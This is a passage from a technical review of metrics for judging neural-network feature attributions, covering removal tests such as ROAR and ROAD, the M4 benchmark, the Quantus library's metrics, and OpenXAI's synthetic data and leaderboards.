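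To measure the leak, they trained a network only on the black-and-white outlines of the pixels removed from images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Basic methods may therefore have scored poorly under ROAR partly because their outlines revealed the class so well.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

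Rong and colleagues' solution is to make the gaps hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the pattern.

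They checked whether removing the most relevant pixels first ranked eight explanation methods in the same order as removing the least relevant first. With a fixed baseline colour and retraining, the rank correlation was −0.01, essentially no agreement. With the new filling, it rose to 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. The version without retraining is called ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

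Agreement between two removal orders is only indirect evidence of validity, because both could share an error. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) identified an error that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the explanations before testing them. Blurring uses no knowledge of the model or the data, so it can't add information about how the model decides. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

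The shape of the removed area is probably the cause. Song and colleagues used ROAR to remove half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice depended on the model, but the rectangle would look like the far better explanation. Blurring pushes an explanation towards such solid blocks. It may also smooth out noise that had disturbed the ranking, so some improvements may be real. Still, a better ROAR or ROAD score alone doesn't establish that an explanation contains more information about the model.

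### Fixes from 2024 onwards

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, to accustom it to missing features before the test. The test then removes only a random subset of the top-ranked features, and never a larger share of the input than was removed in fine-tuning. Because the features removed in fine-tuning don't depend on any explanation, they can't teach the model an explanation's outline, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method.

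Their test of the metric is more direct than checking for agreement. They mix increasing amounts of noise into a good explanation, so the correct order of the versions is known. When important features are removed, a correlation of −1 means the metric ranked the versions correctly, and +1 means it ranked them in reverse. The following results are for GradCAM, a common explanation method that produces coarse heatmaps.

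| Metric | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity (random partial removal, no fine-tuning) | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order, and plain removal did nearly as badly. F-Fidelity did clearly better but was far from perfect. But when Zheng and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, all four metrics recovered the correct order on both image sets, and for one text dataset even plain removal made no errors. The fine-tuned model also differs somewhat from the model being explained, though less than a network trained from scratch does.

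Picard and colleagues change the baseline rather than the model. They describe how filling each gap with realistic content from an image generator can fail. If a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them, a correct explanation marks the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow and the output hardly changes. They instead search for an image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer, so the final layer receives no signal from it. This baseline removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard ones did. It has to be computed separately for each model, and the search may not find the best image. The better trade-off also doesn't prove that the resulting rankings are correct.

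According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), perturbation tests may also compare explanations of language models unfairly, because explanations whose scores have different distributions can lose different amounts of information during the test. The paper adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce feature rankings that maximise the area under the insertion curve, assuming that fidelity as removal curves define it is desirable. They also report good results on several other metrics, which counts against the idea that the network merely exploits the test. But the method inherits the weaknesses of insertion, and high scores on the curves it was trained to optimise aren't independent evidence of its quality.

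### The M4 benchmark

Since every version of the test has known flaws, a natural response is to run several together. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, did this for six attribution methods on nine image classifiers and five language models. The images were 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the texts were film reviews. M4 uses five metrics:

- MoRF, the average fall in the output as the top-ranked features disappear.
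- ABPC, the area between the curves for the two removal orders.
- Infidelity.
- PScore, the similarity between an explanation and the average explanation across many models.
- SynScore, which checks whether explanations find coloured patches that determine the label in specially altered training images.

The scores for ResNet-50 include a random explanation, which exposes the unfamiliar-input problem.

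| Explanation | MoRF (higher is better) | ABPC (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | SynScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

On MoRF, a random explanation does almost as well as GradCAM, because removing almost any pixels damages the output. ABPC largely cancels this effect by subtracting the result for one removal order from the result for the other, and it separates the random explanation from real methods very clearly. SynScore also gives the random explanation a poor score, but it gives the three methods almost identical scores, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. Each of the three methods is the best on at least one metric.

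Across models and methods, MoRF correlated only weakly with ABPC, at 0.29, although both are removal tests. The closest pairs were ABPC with PScore, at 0.58, and infidelity with PScore, at −0.59, where the negative sign indicates agreement because low infidelity is good. A correlation of 0.58 means that one metric accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, so Li and colleagues are generous in calling the metrics in these pairs strongly correlated and suggesting that they could stand in for one another. PScore is also a doubtful measure of fidelity because it relies on the assumption that well-trained models reach their predictions in similar ways. A faithful explanation of an unusual model would therefore score badly.

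Li and colleagues standardised the five scores and combined them to compare methods overall. No method was the most faithful in every case. Integrated Gradients did well on two sizes of ResNet but not on a third. A method designed for attention-based networks usually came first on those networks, though not on the large version of the language model BERT. LIME scored well on text, and they suggest this is partly because its calculation resembles the removal tests. Tests that perturb inputs favour explanation methods that perturb them in a similar way.

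### Why fidelity dominates

Removal tests are easy to run and need no participants, which helps to explain why libraries measure fidelity more than usefulness. Ease doesn't explain why they measure fidelity more than brevity, which is even easier to measure. Robustness also needs no participants, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes robustness and fidelity as the two most studied properties of feature attributions.

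Many researchers also believe that fidelity should come first. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vehicle AI that uses ROAD, calls it the most important quantitative metric because an explanation should represent the model. Li and colleagues consider it a prerequisite for judging whether people can understand an explanation, and they expect other qualities to be easier to analyse once explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge supports this view by showing the danger of a persuasive but false explanation.

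This is a good argument for checking fidelity before relying on an explanation as an account of the model, but a weaker one for checking nothing else. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* concludes that fidelity should not be the sole criterion, since earlier work has questioned whether fidelity metrics are trustworthy. The argument for putting fidelity first is about fidelity itself, whereas the libraries use removal tests to estimate it. A test that ranks noisy explanations above clean ones offers little protection against false explanations.

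The form of the explanations also matters, because a removal test needs only a list of numbers that a program can sort, and a feature attribution is such a list. Li and colleagues chose attributions as an achievable starting point for M4, noting that more advanced explanations, such as prototypes and concepts, may be laborious to evaluate. Møller and colleagues note that even an explanation that marks a set of important features without ranking them is poorly suited to removal curves. The form of explanations accounts for the reliance on removal tests better than resource demands alone, because most metrics in the libraries were written for attributions. This reliance also tends to perpetuate itself, since researchers can evaluate a new attribution method right away but must first devise a test for a new kind of explanation.

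Finally, libraries copy one another. Like Infidelity, the metric Faithfulness Estimate has several implementations, which Le and colleagues found in Quantus, AIX 360 and XAI-Bench. They conclude that such repetition amplifies the existing focus. Copying can't explain why there are so many distinct fidelity metrics, because their totals count each metric once, however many libraries include it. But many of the distinct metrics are similar. Of the 12 in Quantus's faithfulness family, five remove features in ranked order, one restores them in order, and four compare the size of the attributions with changes in the output. A library can therefore offer a dozen fidelity metrics and still depend heavily on one idea and its weaknesses.

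None of the formulas accounts for the reader, and a faithful explanation may be too long to help anyone. Making it readable means leaving features out. A removal test can measure how much each omitted feature changes the model's output, but not whether the reader needed to know about it. A loan applicant may care little that the model relied most on age, which nobody can change, and much more that an unpaid bill had a smaller effect.

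## Quantus: a broad collection of metrics that need no known right answer

The developers of Quantus wanted to collect metrics that researchers had published in separate papers and make them run through a single interface. Most of the developers worked at TU Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute or the University of Potsdam. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, they opened the code repository in March 2021 and released the first package that December. Hedström and colleagues submitted their paper on the library in February 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in January 2023.

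The paper compares Quantus with three other libraries. The last column below adds the count for version 0.6.0 from Quantus' package page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*.

| Category | Captum | AIX360 | TorchRay | Quantus, in the paper | Quantus 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
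| Complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 37 |

The comparison somewhat favours Quantus, since evaluation is not the main purpose of the other three libraries. The total of 37 also overstates how varied the metrics are. Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity take the maximum and the average of the same measurements, and three of the four randomisation metrics are versions of one test. The package page also describes two of the localisation metrics, Attribution Localisation and Relevance Mass Accuracy, in almost the same words.

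### What the user supplies

The user supplies a neural network written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, some inputs with their labels, and either precomputed arrays of explanations or a function that computes them. Robustness metrics need the function, according to Quantus' *Getting Started*, because they also compute explanations for altered inputs. Localisation metrics also need a mask that marks the relevant region of each image.

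Quantus does not come with benchmark datasets. Its tutorials use a small digit classifier and a few ImageNet photographs, but only to demonstrate the code. Two research groups that run the same Quantus metric may therefore get scores that aren't comparable, because they chose different models, data or settings.

Most of the 12 faithfulness metrics are the removal tests and their relatives from the previous section. The other five categories work differently.

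### Robustness: Max-Sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

Both of these metrics add small random noise to an input several times, recompute the explanation each time and record how far it moves. Let e(x) be the explanation of input x, let x′ be a noisy copy of x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a vector:

Max-Sensitivity = max over x′ of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = max over x′ of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

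Lower values are better for both. Quantus also divides Max-Sensitivity by a further norm to rescale it, which the example below leaves out.

The model from the previous section, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0x₄, has the gradient (3, 2, 0.5, 0) everywhere, so an explanation that consists of the gradient scores a perfect 0 on both metrics. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient multiplied by the input is also (3, 2, 0.5, 0), but this explanation changes with the input. If the noise can change each feature by up to 0.1, the explanation can shift by as much as (0.3, 0.2, 0.05, 0), which gives a Max-Sensitivity of 0.36. The Lipschitz ratio reaches its maximum of 0.3/0.1 = 3 when the noise changes only x₁. Doubling the noise doubles Max-Sensitivity to 0.73 and leaves the Lipschitz ratio at 3. The two explanations therefore get different robustness scores, even though they have the same values at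 this input and are both correct for this model.

The Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit where an explanation jumps. Suppose a model outputs 0 for negative inputs and x for positive ones, and the explanation is its gradient, which is 0 just below zero and 1 just above. Between the inputs −0.001 and 0.001, the explanation changes by 1 and the input by 0.002, so the ratio is 500, and it keeps rising as the two inputs approach each other. Max-Sensitivity stays at 1. Captum's developers prefer Max-Sensitivity for this reason and consider it easier to estimate.

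Sampling usually underestimates the largest possible change, because a few random samples are unlikely to include it. Quantus takes 200 samples by default for Max-Sensitivity, but its tutorials often take 10. Testing an explanation method with fewer samples can therefore make it look more robust.

Noise can also change the prediction. If it turns the bank's refusal into an approval, the explanation should change too, and a metric that penalises the change is misleading. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* warns that this depends heavily on the type and amount of noise. Max-Sensitivity has a setting that discards such cases, but it is off by default.

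There is no threshold above which an explanation counts as unstable. In Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, simple gradient explanations of about 20 photographs have Max-Sensitivity scores between 0.009 and 0.045 and local Lipschitz estimates between 32 and 80. These scores can be interpreted only by comparing them with those of another explanation method under the same settings.

### Localisation: the Pointing Game and Relevance Mass Accuracy

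The Pointing Game considers only the brightest point of each heatmap, and its score over a set of images is the share of points that fall inside the object. Relevance Mass Accuracy takes the whole heatmap into account. If M is the set of pixels inside the object and aᵢ⁺ is the attribution of pixel i, with negative values set to zero, then:

relevance mass accuracy = ( Σ aᵢ⁺ for i in M ) / ( Σ aᵢ⁺ for all i )

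Suppose the brightest pixel lies on the bird and has a score of 2, while eight background pixels have a score of 1 each. The Pointing Game records a hit, but Relevance Mass Accuracy is only 2/10 = 0.2. Someone looking at the heatmap would probably notice the eight background pixels, so the lower score describes the heatmap better.

Large objects make both metrics easy to satisfy. If the bird fills 80% of the photograph, a heatmap of random positive numbers will score about 0.8 on either one. Facebook's TorchRay has a version of the test called the *pointing game*, which runs on two public photo collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and can be limited to subsets of difficult images. Quantus users choose their own images, and should at least score a random heatmap for comparison.

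Neither calculation uses the model once the heatmap exists. *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of another library, InterpretDL, notes this about the Pointing Game. A high score is therefore not by itself evidence of fidelity.

The Focus metric in Quantus relies less on human outlines. It combines photographs of different classes, such as two birds and two dogs, into a mosaic and measures how much of the explanation for "bird" falls on the bird photographs. If the classifier recognises birds by the sky behind them, a correct explanation can still score well, because the sky is in the same photographs. But if the dogs also have sky behind them, a correct explanation will mark that sky too, which will lower its score.

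### Complexity and completeness

The Complexity metric is the entropy of the attributions, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It first converts each attribution into a share of the total:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ |aⱼ|

complexity = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the attributions (3, 2, 0.5, 0), the shares are 0.545, 0.364, 0.091 and 0, and the complexity is 0.331 + 0.368 + 0.218 = 0.92. Four equal attributions have shares of 0.25 each and a complexity of ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four features. Lower is better, and an explanation with only one nonzero attribution scores 0.

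Completeness, from the axiomatic category, is the sum rule introduced earlier. For an input x and a baseline x′, it requires:

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the four-feature example with a baseline of zeros, the sum should be 5.5. The table shows both metrics for the three explanations from the previous section and for two new ones.

| Explanation | Complexity (lower is better) | Sum (should be 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
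| A, correct: (3, 2, 0.5, 0) | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| B, two scores swapped: (2, 3, 0.5, 0) | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| C, all scores doubled: (6, 4, 1, 0) | 0.92 | 11 |
| Equal scores: (1.375, 1.375, 1.375, 1.375) | 1.39 | 5.5 |
| Only the irrelevant feature: (0, 0, 0, 5.5) | 0 | 5.5 |

Completeness detects the doubled scores in C, which a removal curve misses. But the last explanation gets the best result on both metrics together, even though it attributes everything to x₄, which the model ignores. A removal test would reveal the error, because removing x₄ doesn't change the model's output.

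Complexity can help someone choose between two faithful explanations of the same prediction. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because a correct explanation of a model that uses all its features equally must get the worst possible score. It is also unsuitable for comparing inputs of different sizes. The maximum for a heatmap of 224 × 224 pixels is 10.8, so a score of 1.39, the worst possible for four features, would be excellent for a photograph.

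Of the other two complexity metrics, Effective Complexity counts the attributions above a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the count is two for explanation A and four for the equal scores. Sparseness uses the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, and is 0.48 for A and 0 for the equal scores. A higher Sparseness value indicates a more concise explanation, unlike with Effective Complexity, so users have to check the direction of each metric.

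Whether an explanation passes the completeness test depends on the baseline. If x′ is (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of all zeros, the required sum falls to 2.5 and explanation A fails. This is reasonable because x₁ has the same value in the input and the new baseline, so it can't account for any of the difference between them.

Another axiomatic metric, Input Invariance, adds a constant to the input and checks that the attributions stay the same if the model's behaviour does. Suppose a model's output is twice the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 10 °C, multiplying the gradient by the input gives an attribution of 2 × 10 = 20. An equivalent model that takes kelvins and subtracts 273.15 has the same output, but its attribution is 2 × 283.15 = 566.3. The metric exposes this weakness of gradient times input, since the importance of the temperature shouldn't depend on the unit.

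### Randomisation: a test and two attempts to repair it

The model parameter randomisation test, or MPRT, comes from the same work by Adebayo and co-workers that compared explanations with edge detectors. It works as follows:

1. Compute the explanation of the trained model's prediction.
2. Replace the learned numbers in the output layer with random ones and compute the explanation again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, recomputing the explanation each time.
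4. Measure the similarity ρ between the original explanation e and each new explanation êₗ, where l is the last layer randomised.

MPRT score at layer l = ρ(e, êₗ)

An edge detector produces the same image at every step, so its similarity stays at 1 and it fails. The test is good at detecting explanations that don't depend on the model. Passing it is much weaker evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can depend on the model's parameters and still describe them wrongly.

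Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) collect several objections that other researchers have raised to how the test works in practice in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One objection is to how the original version prepared the explanations. It rescaled each one by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between explanation methods, and it used absolute values, which discard the difference between evidence for a prediction and evidence against it.

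The order in which the layers are randomised also matters. Randomising the output layer first leaves the lower layers intact, and their strong signals can continue to dominate the network's response. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layers. A faithful explanation may therefore change little, and the test would wrongly penalise it. Starting from the input layer, or randomising all the layers at once, avoids this.

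The objection to the similarity measure most undermines comparisons between methods. Two patterns of random noise have almost no similarity, so an explanation that is pure noise passes easily. Gradient-based explanations of deep networks are often noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to fidelity.

Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs, which they first presented at a workshop in 2023 as *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Smooth MPRT makes N noisy copies of the input, averages their explanations and only then compares the trained model with the randomised one:

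Smooth MPRT = ρ( average of eᵢ , average of êₗ,ᵢ ), with i from 1 to N

They tested it with seven attribution methods on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. As expected, the similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, so these methods did worse once averaging had removed some of their noise. Scores hardly changed for methods that modify how signals travel backwards through the network. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap remained, either because noise had caused only a small part of it or because averaging leaves much of the noise in place. Results changed little beyond N = 50, the number Hedström and colleagues recommend.

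Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole model at once and measures how much the entropy ξ of the explanation rises:

Efficient MPRT = ( ξ(ê) − ξ(e) ) / ξ(e)

If entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A positive score is good, assuming a scrambled model has nothing orderly to explain. A random explanation has about the same entropy before and after the model is scrambled, so it should score close to 0 and no longer rank best.

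Efficient MPRT calculates entropy differently from the Complexity metric. It sorts the attribution values into bins, as in a histogram, and computes the entropy from the share of features in each bin. If the four values in (3, 2, 0.5, 0) fall into four separate bins, their entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four values. Four equal values share one bin and have an entropy of 0. The Complexity metric gives the equal values the higher entropy.

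The repair also replaces one assumption with another. If the trained model uses many pixels to very different degrees, a correct explanation already has high entropy that can rise only a little, so it could score no better than noise.

The three versions need very different amounts of computation. VGG-16 has 16 layers with learned parameters, so the original test needs 17 explanations per image. Smooth MPRT with 50 copies needs 850 if it follows the same steps, and Efficient MPRT needs two. Quantus includes all three, along with the Random Logit Test, which compares the explanations for two different classes.

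### Types of data and explanation

Quantus is mainly a library for feature attributions on images, tables and time series. An explanation has to be an array of numbers with the same shape as the input. In a 2023 presentation, Hedström and colleagues list prototype-based explanations among the methods that produce feature importance, but prototypes in the usual sense, such as three typical sparrows, do not fit this format.

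Only some of Quantus's metrics suit decision rules. Consistency and Sufficiency compare the predictions for inputs with the same or similar explanations, so in principle they would work with rules encoded as numbers. Other metrics remove the top-ranked feature or measure the entropy of the scores, which makes no sense for a rule.

Quantus added support for text late, and that support is still narrow. Version 0.6.0 was the first to accept models from Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of language models, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. It accepts only models that assign a label to a text, such as "positive" for a film review, and not models that generate text. Not every metric suits these models, either. The documentation of Max-Sensitivity lists images, tables and time series as its data types, but not text. Adding a little noise to a pixel barely changes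 a picture, but there is no obvious way to make such a small change to a word.

Quantus has no metrics for explanations of graph neural networks or knowledge graphs, and none for fairness between groups of people. None of its metrics involves human participants. For influential training examples, the package page refers users to a separate library, quanda.

### Releases and maintenance

Quantus releases became less frequent while interest in the library grew. Version 0.6.0 came out on 21 July 2025, more than a year after the previous release, and was still the latest in October 2026. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 21 contributors, 54 open issues and 620 GitHub stars, more than twice as many stars as Le and colleagues had found in December 2022.

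The main change in version 0.6.0 was to speed up five faithfulness metrics, which the developers rewrote to process many inputs at once. According to the package page, the new versions run up to 12 times faster. The developers checked the new code against the old in 30 random runs per sample. For metrics that involve chance, statistical tests showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. The developers then removed the old versions, so reproducing earlier results exactly requires installing an earlier release.

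Earlier updates affected scores more directly. Version 0.3.0 changed the default rescaling of explanations because the old default treated positive and negative values differently. Version 0.3.2 corrected how IROF, one of the removal tests, accumulated its changes and counted image segments. If a paper reports an IROF score without a version number, readers can't be sure which calculation produced it, so the developers ask users to note the version.

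### The developers' own warnings

According to one of two disclaimers on the package page, the researchers who invented the metrics have not verified Quantus's implementations, which may differ from the originals. This is a practical concern because Le and colleagues obtained very different Infidelity values from different libraries.

The other disclaimer is that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims. The developers' example is the use of entropy to represent complexity. In the four-feature table, entropy describes how evenly the scores are spread, but a reader may find an explanation hard to follow for different reasons, such as unfamiliar features. The same group later built MetaQuantus, a separate tool for testing the metrics.

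Quantus also prints a warning whenever a user sets up a metric. The warning lists the settings likely to affect the result, such as the baseline value or the number of samples, and notes that rescaling the attributions or taking their absolute values may distort them. Quantus' introductory guide recommends varying the sensitive settings to see whether the conclusion holds. Users can turn the warnings off with one option, and a published score rarely shows whether anyone followed the advice.

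General warnings are not enough to reveal a faulty experiment. In the ImageNet tutorial, ROAD gives an accuracy of exactly 0 at every step, from 1% to 49% of the pixels removed. A trained network should still recognise some photographs after losing 1% of their pixels, so the zeros probably come from a mistake in the demonstration, such as mismatched labels. The tutorial also applies two metrics with "monotonicity" in their names to the same Integrated Gradients explanations. One returns a pass for every photograph, while the other returns correlations from −0.66 to 0.92. The code ran without an error in both cases, and a user who saw only the passes would have had no reason to investigate further.

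## OpenXAI: tabular data with planted answers, and public leaderboards

OpenXAI supplies the data and models that Quantus leaves its users to choose. Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Harvard University, released it in 2022 with tabular datasets, models already trained on them, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards. It also includes a generator of artificial data, designed so that the right explanation is known in advance.

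### How a planted answer can mislead

Agarwal and colleagues use a four-feature example to show that a planted answer describes how the labels arose, not necessarily how the model works, which is what an explanation is supposed to describe. Suppose researchers build a table with features A, B, C and D, and let only A and B determine the labels. If C closely follows A, and D closely follows B, a model trained on the table may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D would then describe the model correctly but be marked completely wrong against the planted answer, "A and B".

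They credit the objection to Faber and co-workers, who raised it for graph neural networks in 2021. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several related problems that Faber and co-workers identified. A model that has to tell two patterns apart may learn to detect only one and give the other answer by default, so an explanation of the model cannot reveal the second pattern. A badly trained model may miss the planted pattern altogether, and the explanation method then scores poorly because of the model's failure. Scores can also be too high, because a trivial rule that ignores the model can do well if the planted answer is easy to guess.

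Faber and co-workers recommended synthetic data designed to avoid these problems. OpenXAI's developers tried to create such data for tables, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the paper that introduced GraphXAI, does the same for networks.

### The SynthGauss generator

OpenXAI's generator, SynthGauss, prevents a model from substituting one feature for another by making the features independent. With the default settings of 20 features and ten clusters, it works as follows:

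1. Place the ten cluster centres far apart. The centre of cluster 1 has the value 6 for feature 1 and 0 for all the others, the centre of cluster 2 has the value 6 for feature 2, and so on.
2. Pick a cluster at random for each data point and draw the point from a normal distribution around that centre. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of the others.
3. Give each cluster a mask m, a list of zeros and ones that determines which features count. Each feature has a 25% chance of a one, so about five of the 20 features count in a typical cluster.
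4. Give each cluster a list of weights w, drawn at random between −1 and 1.
5. Add up mᵢwᵢxᵢ over all the features and convert the sum into a probability. Points with a probability above the median get the label 1 and the rest get 0.

The planted explanation for every point in a cluster is that cluster's mask, and the weights determine the order of importance.

Agarwal and colleagues support the design with a theorem. If the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a single correct explanation, then the most accurate model possible will follow that explanation. The proof is by contradiction. If that model ranked the features differently, another model with the correct ranking would be more accurate. They assert this gain in accuracy without deriving it.

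Even if the theorem holds, it covers only the most accurate model and, as *XAI-Units* points out, guarantees nothing about the imperfect models that training produces. SynthGauss labels contain no randomness once the points are drawn, so a perfect model could reach 100% accuracy, but OpenXAI's neural network reaches 90.3% and its logistic regression 81.8%. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and it uses the same coefficients for every point, so it can't follow ten different rules.

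Also, the features are independent only within each cluster. Across the whole table, a value near 6 for feature 1 identifies cluster 1, and an accurate model must use this value to apply the right rule. If the mask for cluster 1 leaves out feature 1, an explanation method that sets the feature to zero may correctly find a large effect that contradicts the planted answer.

The bigger drawback is that SynthGauss is unrealistic. In real credit data, income is related to education, age and rent, and relationships like these cause the problem with A, B, C and D. SynthGauss avoids that problem by leaving them out, so it can't show how well an explanation method works when features are related. Users can make the features depend on each other, but then the theorem no longer applies.

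### Eleven metrics, each counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues advertise 22 metrics in OpenXAI. Eight measure fidelity and three measure robustness. The other eleven are the same metrics computed as a gap between two groups of people, so the library has eleven distinct measurements.

Six of the fidelity metrics compare an explanation with a known answer. For example, let the known answer be (3, −2, 0.5, 0.1) and the explanation be (2, 3, 0.5, 0.1). The explanation reverses the ranking of the two most important features and gives the second feature the wrong sign. The first four metrics consider only the K most important features, with K = 2 here.

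| Metric | What it measures | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (FA) | Share of the top K features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement (RA) | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement (SA) | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement (SRA) | Share that match in both position and sign | 0 |
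| Rank correlation (RC) | Correlation between the two complete rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement (PRA) | Share of all pairs of features that are in the same order | 0.83 |

The remaining two fidelity metrics need no known answer. They are relatives of the removal tests, but they add a little random noise to the features instead of removing them. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, adds noise to the top K features, and PGU adds it to all the others:

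PGI = E | f(x) − f(x′) | , where x′ has noise on the top K features

PGU = E | f(x) − f(x′) | , where x′ has noise on the remaining features

Here f is the predicted probability and E is the average over many draws of noise. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Because the noise is small, the altered inputs stay close to real ones, which reduces the out-of-distribution problem. However, both metrics measure the model's sensitivity to a feature, not the feature's contribution to the output.

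The three robustness metrics compare the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in something else. For relative input stability (RIS), this is the input:

RIS = max over x′ of ( ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖ ) / ( ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ )

Altered inputs count only if the model gives them the same predicted label as the original. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces the input with the model's internal values from the first layer of the neural network, and relative output stability (ROS) replaces it with the predicted probabilities.

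In the four-feature example from the Quantus section, gradient times input gives (3, 2, 0.5, 0) at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises by 0.1, the explanation changes by 0.3, or 8.2% of its length, while the input changes by 5% of its length. The ratio of these percentages is 1.65 and, unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, would stay the same if a method doubled all its scores.

### The known answer in the published results

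SynthGauss was built to supply planted answers, but for the published agreement scores, Agarwal and colleagues define the known answer in their appendix as the coefficients of the logistic regression. This is why they can report agreement for real data, which has no planted answers, and why they report none for neural networks.

Reading the answer from the model's coefficients avoids Faber and co-workers' objection completely, because the model uses those coefficients. But it restricts the agreement metrics to a model simple enough to read. It also favours methods that return the gradient, because the gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients and so ranks the features perfectly.

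### What the benchmark found

The benchmark covers one synthetic and seven real datasets, each with a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. It compares random scores with six attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, Vanilla Gradient (the plain gradient), Gradient x Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The table gives the neural networks' PGI results from the paper's March 2024 revision.

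| Dataset and prediction task | Model accuracy | Random | Vanilla Gradient | LIME | Gradient x Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: the planted label | 90.3% | 0.053 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| German Credit: good or bad credit risk | 61.5% | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| HELOC: repayment of a home-equity loan | 73.9% | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
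| Adult Income: income above $50,000 | 84.6% | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS: violent crime if released on bail | 85.0% | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Give Me Some Credit: financial distress | 93.4% | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| Pima: diabetes | 77.9% | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Framingham: heart disease | 80.9% | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

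Vanilla Gradient and LIME score almost the same on every dataset, and SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which the table omits, score close to them. Gradient x Input and SHAP do worse on every dataset except German Credit. On Adult Income, SHAP does no better than random scores.

PGI measures sensitivity, whereas SHAP and Gradient x Input estimate contributions, so SHAP's PGI results don't show that it explains the Adult Income model badly. Gradient x Input gives capital gains a score of zero for someone who has none, but adding noise to that feature may still change the prediction. Picard and colleagues' proof about linear models predicts this pattern.

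The revision also overturned several of the original findings. In the 2022 results, LIME led on sign agreement by 61.6%, and SmoothGrad had the best PGU by 30.7%. On the revised synthetic data with logistic regression, Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all have a perfect sign agreement of 1.000, while LIME has 0.822. All four methods have a PGU of 0.090.

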